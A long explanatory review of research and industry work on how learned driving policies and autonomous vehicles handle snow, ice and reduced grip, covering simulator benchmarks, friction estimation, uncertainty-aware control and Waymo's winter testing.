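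For the BLIP-2 policy, the three-change average covers only a snowy rural road (98.7 per cent success), an urban street at night (86.0) and an urban street in rain (84.8), all with animals. It does not include the hardest setting, a dry urban street by day, where the policy succeeded in 60.6 per cent of runs with cars and 63.6 per cent with animals. This helps explain why the policy did better with three changes than with two. Mallak and Maalouf also argue that some changes offset each other, and the individual results support them. On an urban street with cars, the policy succeeded in 84.8 per cent of runs at night, compared with 60.6 per cent by day.

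Snow was one of the easiest unfamiliar conditions for the BLIP-2 policy, which succeeded in 99.1 per cent of runs on a snowy rural road with cars, but it can be the hardest for a policy without pretrained features. In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same conditions and measured how much of a 20-second run a policy completed before its first failure. A CNN without pretrained features completed 14 per cent of the run in snow, or about three seconds, compared with 30 per cent on a summer night. A policy with DINO features completed 88 per cent in snow, and one using the method of Wang and colleagues completed 96 per cent.

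Mallak and colleagues raised this to 99 per cent by randomly hiding half of the patches from the policy. The features of different patches overlap so much that half of them are enough for driving, and hiding patches at random makes the policy less likely to rely on any particular one. But pretraining alone does not always produce good results. A method that first divided the image into objects, then described each object with a pretrained network, completed only 42 per cent of the run in snow and 72 per cent in the training conditions.

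The pretrained networks had almost certainly been trained on photographs of snowy roads, so snow was new only to the driving policy that used their output. Using such networks is a practical way to prepare a car for winter, but the tests are weaker evidence of how a policy would handle conditions that are also rare in photographs.

The best features are also slow to compute. In the tests by Mallak and Maalouf, BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per image, compared with about 67 milliseconds for CLIP and 40 for DINO. A simulator can pause during the computation, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 33 m in 2.4 seconds.

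### What winter training data add

Averaged over the policies, switching from a rural to an urban road cut success by about 31 percentage points, as did switching from day to night. Replacing cars with animals cut it by 10 points, and adding rain cut it by 7. The largest drop from a single change was 85 points, when autumn was changed to spring. However, the only autumn-trained policy that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from a single recorded drive, so this drop may be due more to too little data than to spring.

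They also trained the same ViT, without pretrained features, on five drives from each of three seasons.

| Training data | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer, dry | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% | 52.4% |
| Rural winter, snow | 98.0% | 49.1% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| Rural spring, dry | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 45.4% |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that training on winter data makes a policy most robust to single changes, while training on summer data gives the best results overall. They suggest that training in snow teaches the policy to rely on features that stay the same when the surroundings change. This is plausible because a policy that has learned to find the road under snow can't depend on lane markings or green verges.

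The comparison doesn't show this, however, because each of the three policies was tested under different conditions. Only one condition listed in the study appears to differ from the snowy training road in a single factor, with animals instead of cars. The winter policy's 98 per cent therefore seems to come from one of the mildest changes. The summer policy's single-factor tests included an urban street and a rural road at night, the two kinds of change that lowered performance most. The 1.5-point difference in the overall averages is also too small to favour summer data with much confidence.

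The benefit of more data is similarly uncertain. Mallak and Maalouf report that success rose by 11.8 points when they increased the data from five drives to fourteen, but the five drives were from spring and the fourteen from summer. When both sets were from summer, the gain was 4.8 points.

Training on more varied conditions improved results in some tests and worsened them in others. When the BLIP-2 policy also trained on summer nights, its success rate on dry urban streets by day rose from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent. When it trained on urban summer days as well, its success rate on the snowy road with cars fell from 99.4 to 94.1 per cent.

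### Whether these policies could slow down

A policy that only steers cannot slow down to drive more cautiously, because something else sets its speed. Mallak and Maalouf are inconsistent about whether the policies they tested controlled speed. In the main text, they say every policy outputs a steering angle and a throttle setting, but in the appendix they describe training only on the error in predicted curvature (how sharply the car's path bends). The policies that Amini and colleagues trained in VISTA also output only curvature. The policies in the factor study therefore probably had no control over speed, but the study reports no speeds that could settle the question.

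Letting the policy control the throttle would have made little difference to the results. A policy that receives a single image and no speedometer reading can hardly tell how fast the car is moving. VISTA also moves the car with a kinematic model, which calculates the path from speed and steering and leaves out the forces on the tyres. The simulated car therefore grips a snowy road as well as a dry one, so slowing down to preserve grip would not help. The study tests appearance shift without the response shift that a slippery road causes.

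This limitation is common. *SceneFactory* (2026), which presents another driving simulator, notes that research on bad weather has mostly examined perception, and that comparatively few studies consider how the vehicle's response changes. Its simulator calculates tyre friction from pavement texture and water depth, so a policy that drove too fast in the rain could make the car skid.

### Relying on the sensor that still works

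Snow can also block or confuse one sensor while another still works. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, trained a policy to give less weight to the damaged parts of its input. It uses a camera and a lidar, and works as follows:

1. During training, a program damages some of the sensor data, for instance by adding mud to the lens or removing a wedge of lidar returns. It records the damage to each pixel as a number M between 0 and 1.
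2. One network per sensor learns to interpret the scene and to predict a variance V for each location, which serves as an estimate of how unreliable the data there are.
3. When the car drives, each location's features are multiplied by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number. A high variance therefore shrinks their influence.
4. A second weight shifts influence from the less reliable sensor to the more reliable one, but never removes either sensor completely.
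5. The policy combines the weighted features and predicts the car's next four positions.

In step 2, training pushes the predicted variance towards

V(damaged) = V(clean) · exp(αM)

For most of the outputs, α is set to 3, so a completely destroyed pixel should get about 20 times the variance it would have if undamaged. The system has learned directly what damaged data look like, so it does not need disagreement between several networks.

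Tao and colleagues tested the policy on 36 CARLA routes that it had not trained on, averaging 1.5 km. The damage lasted for the whole route. They compared the policy with TransFuser, an established policy that also combines camera and lidar but does not estimate their reliability. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| Damaged sensor | Driving score, variance-guided | Driving score, TransFuser | Route completed, variance-guided | Route completed, TransFuser |
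|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 42.6 | 32.1 | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Lidar | 44.9 | 36.4 | 92.5% | 88.7% |
| Both | 38.2 | 24.5 | 86.8% | 77.4% |

The variance-guided policy did better in every case, although scores varied by about 5 to 7 points between runs. Infractions still cut its average score to less than half the maximum. The test routes and some severities of damage were new, but the kinds of damage were the same as in training. The variance estimate failed to detect at least one kind of fault, a colour shift in the camera image, which raised the variance by only 10 per cent.

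The system probably learned not to slow down when its sensors fail. Its training targets are the timed positions that CARLA's autopilot reached, and Tao and colleagues left these unchanged when they damaged the sensor data. The policy was therefore trained to match the speed of a driver with a clear view, even with mud on the lens. The loss function penalizes errors less when the policy's estimated uncertainty is high, but it never rewards a slower path.

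The policy also outputs a single uncertainty value for its whole planned path, and this value rises when the damage is severe. Tao and colleagues suggest passing it to a safety controller, which could slow the car down, but they did not test this. None of the damage made the road slippery.

### Whether general knowledge about snow changes the speed

A vision-language model (VLM) is a large network trained on images and text from the web. If someone shows it a snowy street and asks how to drive there, it can probably recommend driving slowly, because that advice is so common in its training text. A driving policy built on such a model might therefore slow down in its first snowfall, even if its driving data included no snow.

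To test this, researchers would have to record the model's speed or following distance as it drives in snow, without telling it about the weather. No test of this kind appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is from *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of connecting a VLM to a car's controls in CARLA. The simulator has no built-in snow, so the researchers drew snow and slush on the road and reduced the tyre friction to match.

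In the first approach, an earlier design called VLM-MPC, the model assesses the driving conditions and chooses the desired speed and following distance itself, and a conventional controller carries out these choices. In the test that best shows how this works in snow, a car ahead braked hard to a stop. VLM-MPC succeeded in all 18 runs on a dry road but only 9 of 18 on snow. It never came close to hitting the car ahead, but in the nine failed runs it took snowy curves too fast and left its lane.

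In separate tests without snow, the model's average following distance was about 51 m on a clear day, in fog and at night. It was therefore cautious about distance in all three conditions, but no more so when visibility was poor. The model had been asked to consider the conditions and still drove too fast in snow, which is weak evidence against the idea that general knowledge produces the right speed there. However, Yang and colleagues reproduced the design as a rival to their own, and they had to add a simple steering controller, which may have contributed to the lane departures.

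Their own system gives the model a much smaller job. Every two seconds, it labels the road surface as dry, wet or snowy and describes the weather and lighting. A fixed table turns the surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The controller then has to keep the car within

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here aₓ is the acceleration or braking along the road, and a_y is the sideways acceleration in a bend, which equals v²/r at speed v and radius r. Braking and turning share the tyres' grip. In a bend with a radius of 50 m, the highest speed the tyres can hold is about 71 km/h at a μ of 0.8 and 36 km/h at 0.2. At those speeds, no grip remains for braking, so the controller slows down before the bend to keep some grip in reserve.

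This system succeeded in all 18 snowy runs with the braking car. When Yang and colleagues fixed the friction coefficient μ at 0.8, it succeeded in 9, both when it adapted to visibility and when visibility was fixed at its clear-weather value. When it adapted to friction alone, it succeeded in all 18, so adapting to friction kept it on the road.

On an empty snowy road, the system completed all 18 runs at an average of 44 km/h, compared with 59 km/h on the same routes when dry. The version with both friction and visibility held fixed completed 6, all at the lowest target speeds. Unlike the VISTA and sensor-damage tests, this test directly measured a car slowing down for snow. But the car slowed because of a condition-specific rule. The model detected the snow, and the engineers had decided in advance how snow affects grip.

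The model's ability to recognise road surfaces came partly from general knowledge and partly from extra training. Before that training, it labelled the road surface correctly in 84 per cent of test images. Yang and colleagues then trained it on 8,448 labelled images from CARLA, which raised its accuracy to 99 per cent.

The table also has no entry for ice. If the model labelled black ice as a wet road, the controller would use a μ of 0.4 and calculate a braking distance of about 25 m from 50 km/h, but at a μ of 0.1 the car would need 98 m. The table's value for snow, 0.2, matched the simulated grip exactly, but real snow can be considerably more slippery. The controller also has no term that would slow the car on an empty, straight road in case a pedestrian steps out.

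### How ignoring snow can earn a high score

Suppose two policies drive the same snowy road in VISTA. One drives at 50 km/h, as it would in summer, and the other slows to 27 km/h. If both stay in their lane for 6.7 seconds, both score 100 per cent, although the first has covered 93 m and the second 50 m. The score measures robustness, meaning how well a policy keeps driving when conditions change, but not caution, because it does not include speed.

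Training a driving policy for robustness can make it less cautious. The easiest way to steer equally well in summer and winter is to respond only to what the two have in common, such as the course of the road. If pretrained features represent snowy and dry roads similarly, they help the policy steer on snow but make it less likely to slow down there.

Mallak and colleagues also trained a policy on scenes where they had replaced one object's features with those of a word for another, such as "house" for a tree. This raised its average success by a further 1.7 per cent. If engineers replaced dry tarmac with snow in the same way and kept the original driving commands, they would teach the policy to drive on snow as it would on dry tarmac. That might be right for a policy that only steers, but one that controls its speed would learn not to slow down for snow.

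To test whether a policy drives more cautiously in snow, researchers would have to record its speed on the same route with and without snow, in a simulator where snow reduces grip, as Yang and colleagues did. The test would also need a ploughed road with good grip, to check that the policy does not slow down just as much when only the verges are white.

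## Test vehicles on slippery surfaces

The controller that Yang and colleagues tested slowed down for simulated snow because a table gave it the right friction coefficient. On a real road, a car has to estimate grip from its own sensors. Tests on snow and ice show how well learned systems can do this, and whether they use the estimate to drive more cautiously or only more skilfully.

### Why gentle driving reveals so little

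Gentle braking slows a car equally on ice and asphalt, so the only sign of the surface is that the wheels slip slightly more on ice. A standard simplification called the brush model, which treats the tread as rows of elastic bristles, shows how small this difference is. The braking force F on a tyre carrying a weight N is

F/N = μ·[1 − (1 − cs/(3μ))³] ≈ cs − (cs)²/(3μ)

Here s is the slip, c is the tyre's stiffness relative to its load, and the approximation holds for small slips. The first term, cs, then accounts for almost all the force, and it does not contain μ. With a c of 20 on both surfaces, the formula gives these slips:

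| Driving | Slip at μ = 0.7 | Slip at μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising (F/N = 0.02) | 0.101% | 0.104% |
| Braking at about 1 m/s² | 0.53% | 0.62% |
| Braking at about 1.9 m/s² | 1.05% | 1.89% |

At a steady 50 km/h, the tread's speed differs between the two surfaces by less than half a millimetre per second. A 2.5 per cent change in tyre stiffness, which varies with temperature, wear and pressure, would have the same effect. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, write that the sensors in production cars can't measure such small slips. They add that automatic emergency braking systems calculate as if the road were dry, to avoid false alarms.

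Hariharan and colleagues looked for other signs of a slippery surface in ordinary driving. They recorded about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice in an electric car with winter tyres. One classifier used four statistics calculated over four seconds of cruising, such as how quickly the wheel slip fluctuated. It correctly identified 98 per cent of samples from grippy roads and 92 per cent from slippery ones. A neural network given two seconds of raw wheel speeds, torques, accelerations and steering data scored 99 and 89 per cent.

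These figures are probably too optimistic. A new four-second sample started every tenth of a second, so neighbouring samples shared 3.9 seconds of data. The researchers assigned samples to the training and test sets individually, so many test samples were near copies of training samples. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that data may have leaked between the two sets, and they judged performance on separate drives only by inspection.

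Even if the figures held up, false alarms would be a problem where ice is rare. If 1 per cent of driving were on slippery roads, about two-thirds of the first classifier's alarms would be false. Smoothing the output would remove some of them, but it delays detection by about three seconds, or 42 m at 50 km/h. The study also left out wet roads and slush, so it does not show whether the method can distinguish black ice from a wet road.

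### Inferring grip from recent motion

A car's motion can provide much more information about grip when a manoeuvre requires more tyre force than a slippery road can supply. Suppose a policy steers for a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². The car achieves that on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but reaches no more than 2 m/s² at 0.2. A network that receives only the current speed and steering angle gets the same input in both cases. If it was trained on equal amounts of both, its best single prediction is the average, 2.5 m/s², which is too low for the first road and too high for the second.

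Adding the last few commands and the resulting motions to the network's input solves this problem. On the slippery road, the input then includes a command for 3 m/s² that produced only 2 m/s², so the network can predict the next movement correctly without a friction sensor or any variable labelled "friction". *Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes such a network, which uses four past pairs of states and commands to predict how an unmanned ground vehicle will move on unknown surfaces.

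The history of the car's recent motion helps the network only if it includes a manoeuvre hard enough to show how much grip the road has. If no manoeuvre since reaching the ice has called for more than 1 m/s² of acceleration, the car has moved almost as it would on asphalt, and the network can't predict how it will respond to a hard turn. The training data must include hard manoeuvres too. *TOAST* (2022), which tested a learned vehicle model in a simulator, found that the model's training data had to include sliding at the limit of grip as well as slower and faster laps of a track. Recordings of careful drivers contain very little sliding of this kind.

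Nathan Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford tested a history-based network on a full-size car, a Volkswagen GTI, and published the results in *Science Robotics* in 2019. According to Stanford University's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019), the network learned from drives at Thunderhill Raceway in California and on an icy track near the Arctic Circle, along with 200,000 trajectories generated by a physics model. It then controlled the car at the limit of grip at Thunderhill and performed about as well as a conventional physics-based controller, even though it received no information about friction.

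The result on slippery roads was less direct because the comparisons took place in simulation. The network outperformed the physics-based system at high and low friction, and especially when the two were mixed. Spielberg's (2022) slides, *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, help explain the advantage on mixed surfaces. When the researchers fitted the physics model to the combined data, it had to use one average set of parameters, while the network could adjust its predictions to the surface.

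Using an average friction value can be dangerous on the slippery part of a road. In a bend with a radius of 50 m, a model that assumes a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.45 allows about 53 km/h, but at a true μ of 0.2 the car can hold the bend only up to 36 km/h. *Improving Deep Dynamics Models for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Latent Mapping* (2023) reports that, in autonomous racing, a learned model without surface information overestimated how fast the car could take certain corners on slippery ground because its training had averaged over all the surfaces.

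### Skill at the limit of grip

Later work used learned models to plan several steps ahead. In Spielberg's slides, a controller with a neural vehicle model raced about as well as a physics-based one on a high-friction surface and better on a low-friction one. The slides also report racing on ice "within 20cm", presumably of the planned path. In Spielberg's 2021 thesis, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling*, the neural controller matched or beat a physics model tuned separately for each test track, so knowing the surface in advance did not give the physics model an advantage over the neural controller.

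Other researchers have used drifting, in which the car corners with its rear tyres sliding. In *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, Djeumou, Goh and colleagues (2023) replaced the brush model in an existing controller with a neural tyre model. With less than three minutes of driving data, a modified Toyota Supra could drift at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and follow its path four times as accurately as with the brush model. They built physical assumptions about tyres into the network, which probably explains why it needed so little data. The network in *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (2024) instead learns how front-tyre force varies with slip entirely from vehicle data, with no prior assumption about the relationship.

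These cars drive skilfully at the limit of grip, which a cautious car would mostly avoid. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, a racing controller would take the bend of 50 m radius at nearly 36 km/h. At 28 km/h, turning uses only 60 per cent of the available grip, which leaves 80 per cent for braking because the two forces combine at right angles. A controller with a perfect friction estimate could drive at either speed depending on its objective, and one built to minimise lap time would use the estimate to go faster.

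Skill at the limit of grip still matters for safety, since even a careful driver can hit an unexpected patch of ice and need to recover. But a small tracking error on ice is evidence of control, not of a sensible speed.

One part of Spielberg's thesis aimed to make the controller more cautious. A neural model does not indicate where it lacks training data, so Spielberg trained a network to estimate the uncertainty in the controller's vehicle model. The controller could then avoid highly uncertain manoeuvres while still pursuing its original goal. On ice, this could keep the car from attempting a turn it had never tried at that speed.

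### Updating the model after grip falls

*MetaKoopman* (Selim, Bhat and Johansson, 2026) reports the most relevant road-vehicle test, which used a 17-metre, 37.5-tonne Scania truck and trailer. A neural network converts recent motions and commands into a longer list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the list by a matrix approximately predicts the next state. While the truck drives, the system uses a formula to re-estimate the matrix from the latest measurements, without retraining the network.

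The formula is easiest to follow with a single number, k, the ratio of actual to requested deceleration:

k = (k₀w + Σxz)/(w + Σz²)

Here k₀ is the estimate from training, w is the weight given to it, z is a requested deceleration and x is the resulting deceleration. Suppose k₀ is 1, w is 9, and the truck requests 3 m/s² on ice but gets 1. The updated estimate k falls to 0.67 after one such measurement and 0.44 after five, approaching the true ratio of 0.33. If the truck requests only 0.5 m/s² and gets it, every measurement is consistent with normal braking, so k stays at 1.

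Selim and colleagues collected more than 10 hours of data, including drives on public highways in sun, rain and snow. On the truck data, the system's average squared prediction error was 0.060 in normalised units, compared with 0.089 for the best competing system listed, which also adapts while driving.

The truck was tested at a closed proving ground in February and March 2025. In one test, it had to stop at a marker after passing from grippy snow onto polished ice. Models that did not adapt underestimated the stopping distance, so the truck consistently overshot the marker, but it braked accurately with the adapting model. In another test, a virtual obstacle appeared on a snowy road, too close for the truck to stop. The planner tried to brake anyway with the non-adapting models but changed lanes with the adapting one. The main text does not report stopping errors or the number of runs,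 so these tests show that the method can work but not how reliably.

The lane change makes sense physically. A vehicle travelling at speed v that could use all its grip sideways would need about 2v√(w/(μg)) of road to move sideways by a distance w, where μ is the friction coefficient. This length is proportional to speed, while braking distance is proportional to speed squared. At 50 km/h and a μ of 0.7, moving 3.5 m sideways takes about 20 m and stopping takes 14 m, so braking is better. At a μ of 0.2, the swerve takes about 37 m and stopping takes 49 m. A long truck needs more room to swerve than this, but the best manoeuvre can still change with the grip.

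*Experimental investigation of a maneuver selection algorithm for vehicles* (2022) treats this choice as a learning problem. Its authors argue that learning directly from raw sensor readings would take an unrealistic amount of data, so they first use a physical model to estimate a few properties of the ground, then train an algorithm to choose a manoeuvre from those estimates.

A car that learns about ice only after reaching it may still be unable to stop in time. Suppose a car at 50 km/h starts braking with all the grip available at a μ of 0.2, expecting to stop in 49 m. If μ drops to 0.1 after 20 m, the car needs 78 m in total, even if it updates its model immediately. To stop in time, it would have had to brake earlier or approach more slowly, before it had any evidence of ice. Selim and colleagues show that a vehicle can respond well to a loss of grip, but not that it can prepare for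 one.

### What a closed course leaves out

On a proving ground, the engineers choose the surface and the manoeuvre. The truck's obstacle was virtual, so a mistake did not cause a collision, and a professional safety driver was on board. On a public road, a lane change might put the truck in front of another vehicle, so the cautious choice could be to drive slowly enough that no swerve is needed.

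A closed course also makes it easy to test the brakes. Vehicles can slide there repeatedly to collect data, whereas a hard stop to measure grip on a public road could cause the vehicle behind to crash. A policy could wait for an empty stretch of road, but only if it gave enough weight to the information to brake for it.

The tests also often use surfaces like those in the training data. Stanford's network had learned from an icy track, and Stanford University reports that it performed poorly in conditions it had not experienced. Selim and colleagues' data included snow, though they added the polished-ice trials to the test set. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes a stricter test for an off-road vehicle. Its training data come from 2.2 hours of driving in spring, summer and autumn, while 34 per cent of the test set comes from winter, with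 thick ice and snow 15 to 23 cm deep. This is close to a vehicle's first real snowfall, but predicting the vehicle's motion well would not show that the vehicle chose a cautious speed.

### Lane keeping trained for snow

*Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie, December 2025) presents two reinforcement-learning methods for keeping a car in its lane on snowy roads. AR-RDPG removes snowflakes from the camera image, estimates the centre line and uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. AR-CADPG learns directly from the camera image and uses an attention mechanism to give more weight to the useful parts.

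Both methods train against an adversary, a second network that interferes with the controls:

executed command = 0.9 × policy's command + 0.1 × adversary's command

The adversary learns to disturb the policy's commands in the way that lowers the reward most. This prepares the policy for a car that does not respond exactly as commanded, although disturbed commands only partly resemble limited grip.

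Aghdasian and colleagues compared DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning method for continuous controls, with AR-DDPG, which adds an adversary to it. They trained both in the CARLA simulator with artificial snowflakes, missing lane markings and a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.6, then tested them on 50 random routes with μ lowered to 0.5.

| Method | Root-mean-square lateral error | Standard deviation |
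|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.42 m | 0.22 m |
| AR-DDPG | 0.34 m | 0.17 m |
| AR-RDPG (with memory) | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| AR-CADPG (with attention) | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |

Adding memory reduced the error by about a fifth compared with AR-DDPG. The memory receives the car's position in the lane, heading and speed, but not the commands, so it has less direct evidence of grip than Stanford's network. The method with the lowest error has no such memory, which suggests that much of the improvement came from interpreting the image better.

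The simulated road was also not very slippery for a snowy road. Aghdasian and colleagues describe its friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5 as typical of ice or compacted snow, but Müller and Müller measured values that low on roads without snow, and Siltanen's tests on snow gave less than half that value. The test was closer to driving on a slippery wet road, with snowflakes drawn over the image.

Aghdasian and colleagues also tested the policies on a small robotic car with a Jetson Nano computer. They laid a track of tatami mats with missing lane markings, scattered artificial snow and added patches of oil to reduce grip. After additional training on real drives, AR-CADPG followed the path more steadily than AR-RDPG and recovered better from disturbances. They give no error figures for the car, and the additional training had already exposed the policies to its sensors and controls.

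The reward was also designed for snow. It penalised distance from the lane centre, abrupt controls and excessive throttle, so it encouraged the car to drive gently. The study provides evidence that training for one condition improves lane keeping in a similar one. It does not report whether the policies slowed down when μ fell from 0.6 to 0.5, which would have been a simple test of caution.

### Choosing a speed from uncertainty

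An older experiment did connect speed to uncertainty. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted robots to learn from collisions without damaging themselves. Their system used an ensemble of networks with dropout to predict, from a camera image and a planned sequence of commands, whether the robot would hit something. It then calculated a pessimistic probability of collision:

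P = L(m + aσ)

Here m is the networks' average output, σ is the spread of their outputs, a sets the degree of pessimism, and L is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The planner chose the commands with the lowest cost, which for a car with target speed v* is

|v* − v| + λPv²

The second term penalizes fast collisions more than slow ones. If P does not depend on speed, the best speed is 1/(2λP), or the target speed if that is lower. For example, with a target of 1.2 m/s, a λ of 5, an a of 1 and an average output of −3, P is about 5 per cent when the networks agree, and the car drives at its target speed. If the spread of their outputs rises to 2, P rises to 27 per cent and the best speed falls to 0.37 m/s. The car therefore slows down in unfamiliar places without an explicit rule to do so, although the engineers do specify that speed makes collisions worse.

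Kahn and colleagues tested whether using uncertainty helped or whether any added caution would have worked as well. In a simulation with a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, they replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one made it safer only by making the drone much worse at its task. The uncertainty-based version balanced safety and task performance better, so its benefit did not come only from slowing the drone everywhere. Most studies of cautious driving do not include this comparison.

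On a real quadrotor with a target speed of 1.6 m/s, accounting for uncertainty substantially reduced collisions, especially fast ones, but the drone took longer to approach the target speed. The researchers also tested a one-tenth-scale car, which learned to avoid an obstacle and side walls from about 15 minutes of experience. The version that accounted for uncertainty had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than one that ignored it, and reached comparable speeds. By the end, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70 per cent of runs. The quadrotor results are more convincing than the 13 per cent difference, which is weak evidence because the car experiment had only two repetitions.

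The method slows a vehicle before it starts to lose control, which none of the friction estimators can do. However, it learns from real collisions, and even gentle ones are unacceptable in a full-size car on a public road. It also assumes that engineers know the vehicle's dynamics at least approximately, and it would probably miss black ice because it relies on camera images.

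## Road testing and service in winter

A small test car can learn from gentle collisions, but a company that carries passengers has to prepare its cars for ice some other way. Waymo gives its cars practice on snow before it offers rides in snowy conditions. Even a perfect winter record would therefore not show how a learned policy handles conditions that are new to it.

### Snow tests from 2012 to 2025

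The Google project that became Waymo tested modified Lexus cars on public roads near Lake Tahoe in 2012. Fortune (2017) reported that in March 2017 Waymo was testing Chrysler minivans there and collecting snow data to train its software. The company then moved its winter testing to Michigan. Waymo wrote at the time that it wanted to assess its sensors in wet, cold conditions and teach the cars to handle skids on icy, unploughed roads.

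Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana said in September 2025 that the remaining difficulty was less the falling snow than the way snow completely changes the road, Westword reported. People have some understanding of how to deal with that, she said, but a machine-learning system "just needs more cycles". Waymo evidently did not expect a policy trained in Phoenix to handle winter driving without further training.

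Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, a post from October 2025, describes the company's method in four steps:

1. Understand the challenge. Engineers sort winter conditions by what is in the air, on the road and beside it, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and collect drives in them.
2. Design solutions that generalise. Waymo wants one system that can drive in both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver.
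3. Validate the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On the closed courses, engineers deliberately create extreme situations such as a loss of traction on ice.
4. Expand the service once the system passes the company's safety checks, with guidelines on when the cars may operate in local conditions.

The first step relies on people naming the hazards in advance. They can do this for winter, because slush and ice are well known, but the step helps little with hazards nobody listed.

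In the same post, Waymo reports that, by its own count, it has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. The snow mileage may be enough to train on, but it is far too small to establish a crash rate. Khattak and colleagues found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres on Interstates during snowstorms. At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.5 crashes in 50,000 miles (80,000 km), and Waymo would need about 320,000 crash-free miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars crash less often. City streets have a different crash rate, so this is only a rough guide to the mileage needed.

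### How the cars detect snow and respond to it

Waymo writes that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. The car also uses what it "feels" and what it can infer from other road users. When it detects lower traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking.

A camera or lidar can detect a snowy surface before the car reaches it, but the car can't detect a loss of traction until its tyres are on the ice. Other vehicles can provide an earlier warning by slowing or sliding, though people typically slow down less than hard snow requires.

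*Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, told The Verge that the existing system was already trained on icy roads and could handle challenges like black ice. He cited sub-zero temperatures in Austin the previous winter. In Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*, Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, calls black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors." Both statements can be true if the cars handle black ice by reacting to a slide or by slowing whenever ice is likely. But Chen's claim is hard to assess because he gave no speeds, stopping distances or number of encounters.

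The post also doesn't state how much the cars slow down on snow. Waymo describes the response as consistent and thoroughly tested, which would fit slowing from 50 km/h to 45 km/h or to 27 km/h. At a μ of 0.2, a car has to slow to 27 km/h to keep the braking distance it has at 50 km/h on a dry road.

Faster reactions would not make up for the longer braking distance on snow. Smart Cities Dive reports a claim that Waymo's system can respond in under 100 milliseconds, at least three times faster than a trained driver. At 50 km/h, responding in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.3 saves about 3 m, while snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2 adds 35 m to the braking distance.

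Waymo has published more detail about keeping the sensors clear. Hawkins describes tiny wipers for the rooftop lidar and more powerful heaters to defrost all the sensors. Chen said that the fifth generation of Waymo's system can handle cold weather and light snow, and that engineers designed the sixth for severe winter conditions. According to Westword, the sixth generation also has new radar algorithms for tracking objects in rain or snow, and a lidar redesigned to penetrate bad weather.

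Keeping the sensors clean reduces appearance shift because their data stays closer to the policy's training data, but it doesn't improve grip. Waymo presents the cleaning system as a way for the car to continue "without needing to pull over". That makes the service more useful, but if dirty sensors no longer force the car to stop, something else must make it slow down when the road is slippery.

### Sharing reports of slippery roads

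A car that detects ice only when it starts to slide may already be going too fast to stop. Waymo's fleet partly addresses this problem. Chen told Hawkins that when one vehicle encounters a slippery patch, it sends the location to the others so that they have it in advance.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h receives a report of an icy patch 50 m ahead with a μ of 0.1. If it brakes gently, at 1 m/s², on the grippy road before the patch, it would reach the ice at about 35 km/h and could then stop within 50 m. Without the report, it would reach the ice at 50 km/h and need 98 m to stop.

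The first car to reach a slippery patch has no report from other cars, and reports go out of date. If a lorry has since salted the road, later cars slow down unnecessarily. If meltwater freezes after sunset, a report of good grip from that afternoon is worse than none. Such a report also means little if the car that sent it was driving gently, because a gently driven car behaves much the same on ice and asphalt.

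Coverage also depends on fleet size. Waymo has 60 vehicles across 50 square miles (130 km²) in Denver, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Even if all of them are driving, that is about one for every two square kilometres, so a quiet side street might go a long time without a new report.

### Filling the gap in snow data

Snow often makes up less than 5 per cent of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a per cent, according to company estimates Chen gave in the same interview.

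The shortage affects training because a network learns by reducing its average error. If snow supplies 1 per cent of the examples and the error on them doubles, the average rises by only about 1 per cent. Training therefore gives the problem little weight, and a tester who looks only at the average could miss it. Engineers can show the network the same snowy drives more often, but this does not add kinds of slush that were never recorded.

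Waymo therefore relies partly on simulation, and Chen said it was bringing generative models into that work. A generative model learns from recordings to produce new images or sensor readings. If it also predicts how the scene will change in response to the car's actions, researchers call it a world model. A typical closed-loop use would go like this:

1. Start from a recorded street or a description of one, and generate the same street under snow.
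2. Give the resulting sensor data to the driving software.
3. Move the simulated car according to the software's commands, and generate what it would see next.
4. Collect the failures, and use them for further training or testing.

Waymo's October 2025 post illustrates the idea with a simulated drive down a snowy Bourbon Street in New Orleans, which had just had what the company calls a once-in-100-year snowfall. Such snowfalls are too rare there for Waymo to rely on them for road tests. Chen also described models that distinguish wet, powdery and slushy snow and feed this information back into training, which should help engineers make better use of the real recordings.

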